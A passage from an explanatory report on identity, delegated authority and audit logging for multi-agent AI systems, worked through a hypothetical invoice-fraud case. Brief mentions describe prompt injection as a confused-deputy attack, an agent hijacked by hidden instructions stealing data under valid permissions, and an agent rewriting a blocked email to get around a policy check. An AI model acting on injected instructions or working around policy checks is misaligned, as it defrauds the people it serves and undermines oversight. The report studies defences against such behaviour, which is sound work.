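In the invoice case, one company controls all the agents and nobody is trying to hide the links between them, so the orchestrator only has to record its own ID whenever it starts a sub-agent.

### How organisations issue agent identities

Only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

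Microsoft offers one alternative in Entra, its system for managing identities and access. A company creates a template, called a blueprint, and uses it to create one or more agent identities. Each identity has its own identifier and can have its own access rights. The company in the invoice case could create one blueprint and 21 identities, but the number is up to the company. If it ran all 20 sub-agents under one identity, the log would show that identity instead of the clerk's name, but still not which sub-agent had acted.

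Entra also has two roles, owner and sponsor, for the people answerable for an agent. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as the technical administrators who configure and operate the agent. Sponsors are accountable for its purpose, access reviews and lifecycle decisions, such as when to retire it. In the invoice case, an engineer might be the owner and the head of accounts the sponsor. The clerk who started the batch would be neither, so the company would still have to record who set each task.

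A sponsor's name helps only while that person is around to answer. When a sponsor leaves, the company has to appoint a successor or withdraw the agents' identities. Otherwise it will have agents with access to its files and nobody deciding whether they should keep that access. Similarly, when an agent keeps working after the person who started it has logged out, the company needs a rule on whether the agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or require new approval.

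Agents with separate identities can still share credentials. According to Microsoft, the credentials that authenticate an agent identity are kept on the blueprint, and the agent uses them to request access. A thief who obtained them could presumably act as any of the 21 agents, and the log would name whichever one the thief chose. Identities created from the blueprint also inherit the permissions the company grants to it, so a company that wants only some sub-agents to edit bank details must keep that permission off the blueprint.

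Microsoft says the activity logs for Graph, the interface through which software reaches many of its services, do not distinguish agents from other kinds of identity. An investigator has to combine these logs with sign-in logs to identify the entries that came from agents.

Another approach is to issue a short-lived credential when a piece of software starts. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. A small program on each machine checks the software requesting a credential, including the user account it runs under and a digital fingerprint of its code package, and issues one only if these match what the company has registered. Thousands of copies can obtain credentials without anyone enrolling them one by one, and a stolen credential soon expires. But SPIFFE identifies running processes, and several agent instances can share one process. If the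 orchestrator runs all 20 sub-agents in one process, they will share a credential unless the developer adds an identifier for each.

Short-lived credentials partly answer the objection that instance identities would overwhelm any registry. If each of the 30,000 or so agents running at once on Anthropic's internal platform lasted ten minutes, the company would need about 4.3 million new identities a day. At a kilobyte each, they would take up only 4.3 gigabytes, but no sponsor could decide millions of times a day whether an agent should have access. People therefore have to review the template used to create the agents and leave software to issue, link and retire the identities. The software can cancel a credential as soon as a sub-agent finishes, but it has to keep the identifier and its links for as long as someone might complain about what the sub-agent did.

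This division of labour doesn't help with reputation, since an instance that lasts ten minutes has no time to build a record of good conduct. Reid and colleagues observe that without a persistent identity, an agent with a bad record can return under a new one. For short-lived instances, the reputation would have to belong to the company behind them.

No single party can keep all this information accurate. The model's developer has to provide verifiable information about the model's origin and abilities, and announce material changes such as further training. The agent's developer has to build the software that issues credentials and carries proof of who authorised the agent. The deployer has to set identity rules that suit its own use, withdraw old credentials and recheck its agents when the model changes. If the vendor replaced the model overnight without telling anyone, "invoices-v3" would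 refer to a different system the next day. This worry is realistic, since Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

### Adoption and NIST's unfinished work

Agent identities are useful inside a company as soon as it issues them, but they have little value between companies until others can recognise them. A bank that receives a payment request from "invoices-v3:15" learns nothing from the name if it can't check the signature or doesn't know what the certificates mean. The first companies to adopt IDs would therefore have to invest in them before seeing much of the benefit. Chan and colleagues contrast IDs with tools for undoing an agent's actions, which help even if few others have them. Reid and colleagues add that vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google may adopt incompatible standards, so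 that agents built on one vendor's system can't use another's identity checks.

Chan and colleagues are encouraged by HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, which became standard without central enforcement because browser makers, search companies and other organisations pushed for it. Banks could similarly ask for IDs when agents make large payments, and online services could limit requests from agents without IDs. The 2024 proposal stops short of requiring an identity for every instance everywhere. It recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Starting with these cases seems right, because a $50,000 payment justifies more trouble than a search for a supplier's address.

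There is no official US standard yet. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks industry about the main design choices, including whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. NIST released the paper on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents, but has yet to draft a description of it. It has released a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"),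 and continues to invite feedback.

### What 21 identities would reveal

Suppose the company had given each agent an identity before the clerk started the batch. The entries that matter might look like this.

| Instance | Started by | Action |
|---|---|---|
| invoices-v3:00 | The clerk | Started 20 sub-agents |
| invoices-v3:07 | invoices-v3:00 | Changed the supplier's bank details |
| invoices-v3:15 | invoices-v3:00 | Paid $50,000 to the account on file |

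An investigator would know which saved context to open to find the letter. If someone had noticed the change in time, the company could have blocked sub-agent 07 and let the other 19 continue. But the investigator would probably look first at sub-agent 15, because it made the payment. Nothing in these three lines connects that payment to the earlier change, so the investigator would have to notice that both involved the same supplier entry.

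The identities also don't show whether sub-agent 07 was allowed to change the bank details. If the company granted that permission through a shared blueprint, all 21 agents had it, whatever their task. A certificate stating that invoice agents may edit supplier records wouldn't settle this either, because it wouldn't show what the clerk wanted from this batch. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that authentication establishes who is connected, but that an agent with valid credentials can go beyond its mandate a moment later. To decide whether sub-agent 07 did so, the company would still have to trace the agent's authority back through the orchestrator to the clerk.

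## The case for a provable chain of authority

On the authority view, who authorised an action, and within what limits, matters more than which agent took it. A sub-agent runs for a few minutes and can't compensate anyone, but the person who gave it permission decided how much to grant and can later answer for that decision. It hardly matters whether the permission went to one agent or to 20 interchangeable copies.

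Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a valid credential is not enough for an agent to use a tool. Each time, the right principal must also have authorised that particular action for that task. They trace authority from the human user through the deployer, the orchestrator and its sub-agents to the tool, and want the user to be able to see how the agents used that authority and contest the result. The deployer can add its own limits, so a user's request isn't enough if company policy forbids the action.

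A tool can check permission before it acts, while a refusal can still prevent the harm. In Bovens's terms, this check is a control rather than accountability, but the permission also gives an auditor or a court a definite standard for judging the action afterwards.

### How an orchestrator passes on a narrower token

A token is a piece of data, usually digitally signed, that a program presents to show what it is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that uses an OAuth token to read someone's itinerary from an airline.

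An orchestrator has to go further and hand part of its permission to other agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard from 2020, define a way for a program to trade one token for another. In the invoice case, it could work like this:

1. The clerk logs in to the company's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, and approves a token for the orchestrator.
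2. The orchestrator sends this token back to the server with proof of a sub-agent's identity, and requests a narrower token that works only in the payment system.
3. The server checks both and, if company policy permits, issues a token that names the clerk as the person represented and the sub-agent as the one acting.
4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the payment system, which checks that it is valid and covers the payment.

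The clerk's token can also list who may act for the clerk, so that the server can refuse anyone else.

Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the token identifies only the clerk and the payment system treats the request as the clerk's. Even impersonation can have a time limit or restricted permissions. The 20 sub-agents in the invoice case had neither, because they used the clerk's own credentials.

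The standard allows narrower tokens but does not require them. The server decides what to issue, and a careless request can result in broader access than anyone intended. A program that requests several permissions at several services is requesting each of those permissions at every one of those services. Suppose a sub-agent has to read supplier records and write payments. A single request for "read" and "write" at both systems would also let it write supplier records, which is what the forger needed. The orchestrator should request a separate token for each system.

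A token can also record how it reached the agent that holds it. It has a field for the current actor, which can contain a field for the previous actor, and so on back to the earliest. A token for the $50,000 payment might name the clerk as the person represented, sub-agent 15 as the current actor and the orchestrator as the previous actor.

The payment system may not use this history to decide whether to allow the payment. Jones and colleagues permit it to consider only the current actor and the token's main contents, such as its permissions and expiry time. The history may be useful to an investigator, but if the company wants an earlier actor's limits to count, its authorisation server has to apply them when it issues the token.

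### Turning a request into enforceable limits

Scope attenuation is the rule that each grant may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. To apply it, the company needs to know which permissions the clerk originally granted, and the instruction "clear these 400 invoices" describes them poorly.

South and colleagues propose a more explicit grant made of three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two so that nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include an address where the user can revoke it.

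The limits can restrict tasks, such as drafting a report, or resources, such as a folder or database. South and colleagues would rely mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. A model may classify different emails as "private" than its user would, but a database either accepts or rejects a change to a bank account number.

Few clerks could write such rules unaided. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's request into formal permissions, which the user then reviews. They extend this to requests between agents. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its own permissions. The accounting agent replies with exact permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the first agent or the user approves them.

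The translation is a weak point because the model may misread the request, someone may trick it into writing broader permissions, and the user may miss an error in a long list of rules. Still, the clerk would review one set of permissions before the batch starts instead of 2,000 actions while it runs.

Explicit grants may also matter in court. A principal can be responsible for acts that looked authorised to a reasonable outsider, even if the principal never authorised them. South and colleagues argue that outsiders who can check a delegation token need to rely less on appearances.

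### The intersection of every grant

An agent's effective authority is whatever every grant in the chain permits. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for building limits into the software that runs agents, writes this as an intersection:

A(k) = G(0) ∩ G(1) ∩ … ∩ G(k)

Here G(0) is the authority of the original principal, G(k) is the authority of the agent that finally acts, and the terms between them are the authorities of the intermediate agents. Adding a link can remove permissions but can't add any. If no permissions are left, the work has to stop.

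Suppose the company's rules let the clerk pay invoices of up to $10,000 without a manager's approval. The clerk's account has no such limit, because the company relies on its clerks to know the rule. The sub-agents hold the clerk's full credentials, so the payment system lets them pay any amount. Suppose too that the clerk had approved a delegation token that did not authorize the orchestrator to change bank details.

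| Link in the chain | May change bank details? | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Company's grant to the clerk | Yes | $10,000 |
| Clerk's grant to the orchestrator | No | $10,000 |
| Credentials the sub-agents hold | Yes | No limit |
| Effective authority | No | $10,000 |

With a token narrowed to the last row, sub-agent 07 could not have changed the bank details, so the forger's account number would not have entered the company's files. Sub-agent 15 could not have paid $50,000 to anyone, so the genuine invoice would have waited for a manager. The manager would have had to make a new grant, because nobody further down the chain can add to the clerk's authority.

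The two limits protect against different losses. If the clerk had forgotten to exclude bank details, the $10,000 limit would still have stopped this payment. But the forger would have received the payment for the supplier's next invoice under $10,000.

This works only if the payment system uses the calculation. Besanson warns that a tool may check a sub-agent's own credentials instead of the authority passed down to it. So the company would have to take the clerk's password away from the sub-agents as well as give them narrower tokens.

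Limits on single actions also don't cap the total. A sub-agent limited to $10,000 per payment could still pay $50,000 in five instalments, and 20 such sub-agents could spend $200,000 by making one payment each. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Sub-agents that share a spending limit need a common counter that each payment updates before the next one goes ahead.

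Besanson ran a simulation that supports checking limits before an action, though it did not test the intersection rule. In the simulation, an agent placed 1,000 orders, and any order above €50,000 needed approval. When the company only audited orders afterwards, an average of 27 such orders went through without approval. Three systems that checked orders beforehand, including SARC, let none through without approval. SARC also slowed spending once the day's total reached €475,000. This cut breaches of the daily limit to 99, from about 937 under a system that had rules only for individual orders. Besanson cautions that another system that slowed spending in the same way would probably do as well. The simulation assumed that the software applied every rule correctly.

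### The confused deputy

The intersection rule prevents the simplest form of the confused deputy problem, in which a sub-agent that is only allowed to read letters gets the forger's change made by one that is allowed to edit supplier records. The request passes from the clerk through the orchestrator and the reader to the editor, and it carries no permission to edit because the reader has none. Under OAuth token exchange, the authorisation server would have to apply the rule when it issues the editor's token, because the supplier database isn't allowed to consider the reader's place in the chain.

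But the rule only covers requesters who are links in the chain, and the forger isn't one. If a single sub-agent may both read letters and edit records, the chain runs properly from the clerk to that sub-agent and doesn't show the outsider whose letter prompted the change. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in a document, as this kind of confused deputy problem. The forged letter contained a false claim rather than a hidden command, but it let the forger use the clerk's authority in the same way.

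Surapani and colleagues would therefore check where the information behind an action came from as well as who granted the authority. Besanson proposes labelling information from outside the organisation and sending high-stakes actions that depend on it to a person. In the invoice case, that person could have phoned the supplier on a number already on file. This would probably have stopped the forgery, but someone would also have to call about every genuine change of bank details.

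Carefully limited grants of authority can also go unenforced at the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools, and Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 tools in its public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent that logs in to one of the protocol's servers can use every tool on it without a separate check for each. An agent that logs in to use a harmless search tool could therefore also use a payment tool on the same server. Requests to tools also don't contain a verifiable reference to the consent behind them.

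### What a purchase mandate proves

Online shopping is a practical test of the authority view, because the buyer, the shop and the payment company seldom share a computer system. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

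Weeks earlier, the customer may have given the agent general permission to shop. The retailer sees a valid token and completes the sale, while only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The companies may also be unable to match their records, because the retailer may recognise the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the customer.

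A purchase mandate is a signed record of what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. In the system Luitel outlines, the provider turns the customer's request into limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the customer approves them. The provider then signs a record that ties these limits to the customer's account, the agent and the task. Anyone who receives the record can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it. If the agent tries to buy something anyway, the retailer compares the order with the limits and refuses it.

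The signature does not prove that the limits match what the customer meant, so Luitel would have the provider keep the original request for comparison. In a dispute between the customer and the provider, that evidence would come from the provider. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose is stronger in this respect because the user signs it.

The companies also need a way to match their records of the same purchase. Luitel suggests attaching a random task reference to every request and recording it in each company's files. The reference would grant no permission by itself and would have to be short-lived, since even a random number can help companies track a customer.

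Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides some of this. According to Luitel, its records can show what limits the user approved and what information each participant received. But AP2 does not determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to record their actions as they happen. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require the evidence to link up across all the companies involved. NIST's concept paper leaves the same problem for later, because its first project would cover agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources.

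### Long chains, foreign tokens and late revocation

OAuth works well for a single grant from a user to an application. But according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to take a particular action once a chain of grants reaches its third or fourth link. No widely used token contains a verifiable chain of grants, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing one grant with the next. If one token allows an agent to "update suppliers" and the next allows it to "edit vendor payment data", a program can't tell whether the permission has become narrower.

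Engineers have begun to propose remedies. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for preserving and checking the list of actors through repeated exchanges, with options to reveal only part of the list. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is a proposal for describing those actors consistently across different types of token. Both are drafts by individual engineers and have no official standing.

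*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result showing that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. In a chain of ten agents, an unverifiable third agent would put the verification of the next seven in doubt.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing an agent's maximum permissions into its credentials, starting with its developer, so that a company's faulty settings could not widen them later. This would protect against mistakes by the people who configure agents as well as by the agents themselves. The proposal is still a design, and the paper leaves detailed proofs and performance tests for later papers.

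Chains that cross between organisations are also harder to verify. Suppose the supplier's agent presents a token from the supplier's own identity provider, the service that verifies its users and agents. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the company receiving the token usually has no prior reason to trust that provider and cannot verify that the grants behind the token were legitimate. South and colleagues discuss credentials that an agent can present without relying on a single central provider. These are better for privacy, because no one provider can follow the agent from service to service. But companies would have to rebuild functions that login systems already have, such as revocation, and would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

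Revocation is difficult even within one company. When an orchestrator exchanges a token, the old one normally stays valid, and the standard creates no close link between the two. Jones and colleagues say cancelling one token may be a good reason to cancel others, but token exchange does not generally cancel them. The clerk might notice the forgery, cancel the orchestrator's token and find all 20 sub-agents still working.

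How much the 20 sub-agents could do depends on how long their tokens last. The standard's examples include one token that lasts a minute and one that lasts an hour. If each sub-agent acted every 30 seconds, together they could take 40 more actions in a minute. In an hour they could take 2,400, which is more than the whole batch required.

Besanson's framework requires that withdrawing any grant also remove the authority of every agent below it. A company can come close by using very short-lived tokens and having the server refuse to renew them. Otsuka and colleagues describe two other methods. An identity provider can alert subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access, or a company can keep the real credentials in a central vault and give each agent only a reference that the company can cancel at once. The vault seems the surest of the three for a batch of payments, though all the work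 could stop if it failed.

### When an authorised action is wrong

Even a perfect chain of authority doesn't make an action right. Suppose the company had allowed sub-agent 07 to update bank details, since suppliers sometimes change banks. The sub-agent could then have accepted the forged letter and changed the account number with a valid token. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to treat cryptographic correctness as proof that an action makes sense. In their example, an agent taken over by hidden instructions steals data from a database while producing a perfect proof that it may use that database.

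South and colleagues reply that resource limits still restrict what an agent can do after someone has tricked it. The company doesn't have to predict every trick to know that no single payment will exceed $10,000. This is a good answer about the size of the harm, but limits must leave room for honest work. The 20 sub-agents that overspent in the earlier example were trying to pay $3 million of genuine invoices. A total limit high enough to let them finish would also permit a very large fraud.

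Tighter limits leave more decisions to people. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system that sends approval requests to the user's own device, so an agent can ask long after the user has logged out. If the clerk had to approve all 400 payments this way, the agents would save little time. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Approval requests are therefore best reserved for rare actions that can redirect many later payments, such as a change of bank details.

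Defenders of the authority view can also reply to the objection by pointing out that somebody chose to grant the permission. If the head of accounts let agents change bank details on the basis of a letter, an auditor can ask the head of accounts to justify that choice, whichever sub-agent made the change. But the choice may have been reasonable and the sub-agent may have used the permission badly. To find out, the auditor would need to know what the letter said, what else the sub-agent read and whether it checked anything before it acted, and a token contains none of this.

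## The case for complete records and accountability metrics

On the records view, accountability depends on evidence of what each agent read and did. This evidence has to outlast the agents. People outside the company also have to be able to check it, because a supplier still waiting for its $50,000 has little reason to take the company's word.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which requires the system to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to decide whether an action broke a rule and who was responsible. Supporters can add that accountability is measurable only through records. If a company promises to answer for everything its agents do, people can tell how well it keeps that promise only by picking some actions and trying to trace each one back to a person.

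### What to record about each action

An audit event is a log entry for one action. Nian and colleagues describe each step by its type, inputs, output, time and context, including who called the agent and whether anyone approved the step. Surapani and colleagues add the scope of the permission and the source of the information behind the action. Together these suggest about ten fields. For the $50,000 payment, they might look like this.

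| Field | Entry for the payment | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07 | Puts events in order and shows whether a permission had expired |
| Task identifier | Batch 311 | Brings together everything the agents did for one request |
| Parent event | Event 5 | Links the payment to the step that led to it |
| Caller | invoices-v3:00 | Identifies who asked for the work |
| Executor | invoices-v3:15 | Identifies the instance that acted |
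| Principal | The company, through the clerk | Identifies whom the agent was acting for |
| Authority used | A token for payments only | Lets an auditor compare the action with the permission |
| Tool | Payment system, with the invoice, account and amount | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| Outcome | Paid $50,000 | Separates completed actions from failed or refused ones |
| Human approval | None | Shows who agreed, to what and when |

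The details in the "tool" and "outcome" fields matter as much as the names. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. Such a log shows that the action happened but doesn't let anyone reconstruct it. They therefore separately measure the share of actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that each entry preserves. If all ten fields are necessary and the company logs every action with only four of them, it would score 100 per cent on the first measure and 40 per cent on the second.

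One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for any change of bank details, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor can't tell whether sub-agent 07 followed the rule, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record.

Failed attempts belong in the log too. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person to approve the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell an honest correction from an attempt to get around the policy.

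### Rebuilding the tree of actions

If every event has its own number and also contains the number of its parent, software can rebuild the whole batch as a tree. Six of the events in the invoice case might be:

| Event | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The clerk asked the orchestrator to clear 400 invoices |
| 2 | 1 | The orchestrator started sub-agent 07 |
| 3 | 2 | Sub-agent 07 read the forged letter |
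| 4 | 3 | Sub-agent 07 changed the supplier's bank details |
| 5 | 1 | The orchestrator started sub-agent 15 |
| 6 | 5 | Sub-agent 15 paid $50,000 |

To find out who was behind the payment, an investigator goes from event 6 to event 5 and then to event 1, where the clerk gave the instruction. Losing an event near the top of the tree disconnects every action below it. If each sub-agent took 100 actions and the log lost event 2, all 100 of sub-agent 07's actions would lose their link to the clerk. If the log lost event 1, every action in the batch would lose that link.

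The path from the payment to the clerk never passes through event 4, where the damage began, because only the altered supplier entry links the two sub-agents. To connect event 4 to the payment, the company would need to record which event last changed the supplier entry and list that event as a source for the payment. The record would then form a network rather than a tree. Nian and colleagues accept that when several agents produce an outcome together, an auditor must recover the relevant part of this network, not just a single chain. Even then, the auditor would know what influenced the payment but not how to divide the blame for it.

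### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if someone can rewrite it unnoticed. The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. The same data always produces the same string, and a tiny change produces a different one. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n − 1))

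Suppose someone at the company edits entry 900 to hide the change of bank details. The entry's hash changes, so it no longer matches the one used to calculate the hash of entry 901, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. But a person who controls the whole log could also replace every hash from entry 900 onwards. Digital signatures prevent this if the person doesn't have the secret key, but the company has it. Protection against the company therefore requires anchoring, in which an outside service stores a copy of the latest hash and returns a dated receipt. If the company later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the stored one.

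Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 allows additions but not deletions, level 2 has a hash chain and level 3 has signatures. Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, set a higher standard. They treat a record signed by the agent or its operator as only a baseline, because it can't satisfy a regulator or insurer who distrusts the operator. They want companies to be able to anchor records with an outside service. The higher standard seems right for the invoice dispute, since the company that signs the log also owes the money.

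Anchoring protects a log only from the moment the outside service receives its hash. If 20 sub-agents each act every 30 seconds, they finish 2,000 actions in 50 minutes. A company that anchors its log once an hour could rewrite the records of all 2,000 before any outsider has the hash. Signing an old log has the same weakness, because the signature can't show that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

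None of these methods can show that an entry was true when it was written. Mih and colleagues warn that matching hashes prove neither truth nor completeness, and that a receipt proves only that someone registered a statement. It helps if the tool writes the entry instead of the agent. If sub-agent 07 falsely recorded a phone call to the supplier, the auditor could see that the telephone system's own log showed no such call.

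Mih and colleagues published their proposal in July 2026 as a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal divides accountability into four questions: whether the agent had permission, which named person authorised the exact action, what the agent did, and whether the surrounding software enforced the rules. Each question would have its own record, and all four records would contain the same hash of the action, so an auditor could match them even if they came from organisations that distrust each other.

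The draft has strict rules on human authorisation. Anyone checking a record must reject a signature that a manager added after the payment but presented as prior consent. They must also judge whether a signature is valid separately from whether to trust the signer. But the draft is far from a standard. It is an individual submission that expires in January 2027, and its sections on the other three questions are still blank. Mih and colleagues mention related drafts, also in progress, including Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture for auditing delegation between agents and Sharif's common log format.

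### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues define attribution completeness as the share of relevant actions whose full chain of responsibility an auditor can recover from the record:

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the company's log contains 2,000 actions and an auditor can trace 1,400 of them to the clerk. Based on the log alone, the figure is 1,400 ÷ 2,000, or 70 per cent. Suppose the sub-agents also made 500 unlogged web searches for suppliers. Nian and colleagues count every relevant action, logged or not, so the correct figure is 1,400 ÷ 2,500, or 56 per cent.

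Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an auditor can recover, starting from the agent that acted. The full chain in the invoice case has three links: the sub-agent, the orchestrator and the clerk. If the 600 untraced entries in the log identify only the sub-agent, the average depth is (1,400 × 3 + 600 × 1 + 500 × 0) ÷ 2,500, or 1.92.

Depth helps locate a fault in the records, but it is a poor measure of success. If the company could trace all 2,500 actions as far as the orchestrator but had lost the clerk's instruction, the average depth would rise to 2 while completeness fell to zero. An investigator would know more about the agents but could not trace any action to a person.

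### What a fair score would need

The company can't calculate the 56 per cent from its own log, because the log doesn't contain the 500 missing searches. It needs an independent count of actions, for example from the payment system, the supplier database and the gateway that connects its computers to the internet. Nian and colleagues' definition implies such a count, though they don't explain how to get one. Even this count will miss agents that the company doesn't know it has, if they use systems that nobody checks. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82 per cent of enterprises had unknown agents.

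The formula also gives every action equal weight. Suppose each of the 400 invoices took four lookups and one payment, and an auditor can trace every lookup but none of the payments. Completeness would be 80 per cent. If the company counted each payment as 50 lookups, the score would be 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400 × 50), or about 7 per cent, which describes its records much better. But weighting actions by the money they move would be too crude, because the change of bank details moved no money itself but caused $50,000 to go to the wrong account.

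A trace can be complete but wrong. The log in the original invoice case has the clerk's username on every line, so a careless auditor might score it at 100 per cent even if someone had stolen the clerk's password and taken the action. Nian and colleagues' formula avoids this by comparing the recovered chain with the true one, but an auditor seldom knows the true chain. A company could estimate its rate of false attribution by planting test actions whose origin it knows. If the log led to the wrong agent or person for ten of 200 such actions, the rate would be 5 per cent. Nian and colleagues' framework includes neither this rate nor weights for consequence. The invoice case suggests that both are necessary, but nobody has yet established how to set the weights.

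Speed matters too, because a bank may be able to recover a payment within hours but not weeks later. Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and the moment when the record is sufficient to detect it. It would be natural to also measure the time to attribution, from when someone complains to when the responsible person is reliably identified. In a survey that the security company Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, detecting and responding to incidents involving agents took hours or even days. The survey doesn't separate out the time spent finding out who was responsible.

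### Three experiments with the authors' own tools

Nian and colleagues present three sets of results, all from tools they developed. One tool, Agent Audit, scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, of which it rated 269 as critical. In 64 per cent of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Such flaws can make logs unreliable, but they are indirect evidence about record-keeping. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 problems in its highest confidence tier, so some may be false positives. When a later version scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives.

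Another system, Aegis, intercepts each tool request before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs its records and links them in a hash chain. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless requests. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 requests.

For 2,000 invoice actions, this would add about 17 seconds, spread over 20 sub-agents. At the same false-alarm rate, Aegis would also interrupt about 24 legitimate actions, which would be more of a nuisance. The results are good evidence that detailed, signed records needn't slow agents down much. But Aegis recorded only the requesting agent and part of the chain above it, so a company could use it and still have low attribution completeness.

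The last experiment tested what an investigator can recover after the logs are gone, using a method that slightly shifts each agent's word choices in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents connected in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent names, its score for attributing text to agents was only 22 to 24 per cent, though competing methods scored 4 per cent at most.

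An investigator might use scores like these to decide where to look first, but they are far too low to establish who did something. The method also needs text, so it might help identify which sub-agent wrote a note about the forged letter, but not which one made a payment with no accompanying text.

None of the experiments measured attribution completeness in a working system. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet done a full audit and can't say what scores a company should aim for.

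### How organisations score today

Nobody has published such a measurement, so the best available evidence is what companies say about themselves. The most relevant figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity management software, paid for the survey and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, helped write the questionnaire.

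The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 28 per cent of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all their computing environments. Another 46 per cent could do so in some environments, 9 per cent couldn't do it at all and 16 per cent were unsure. Strata describes the 28 per cent as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", which is a stricter test. Under the survey's wording, a company that could trace a payment to a scheduling program, but not to the person who set up the schedule, might well have answered yes. The share that can always trace actions to a person may therefore be below 28 per cent.

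These figures count organisations, so they can't be converted into attribution completeness. A company that can trace actions in some environments might trace 95 per cent of all its agents' actions, or 5 per cent. Nobody checked the answers, and there is some reason to doubt them. In the same survey, 45 per cent said they had end-to-end tracing of agents' sessions, but only 28 per cent said they could trace actions everywhere. Perhaps the tracing tools cover only some of their systems, or perhaps respondents understood "end-to-end" differently.

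A second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It had 228 responses in January 2026. It found that 68 per cent of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, and 31 per cent let agents work under human users' identities, as the clerk did. Aembit, another company that sells identity software, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questions. The sponsors of both surveys benefit if companies worry about the problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

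Organisations score better on other questions. In a DigiCert survey reported by PPC Land, between 52 and 54 per cent of organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia could trace an AI's decisions to the source data and model. That ability would not be enough in the invoice case, where the company could identify the letter and the model and still not know which sub-agent had accepted the forgery or who had set its task.

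### What EU law requires of logs

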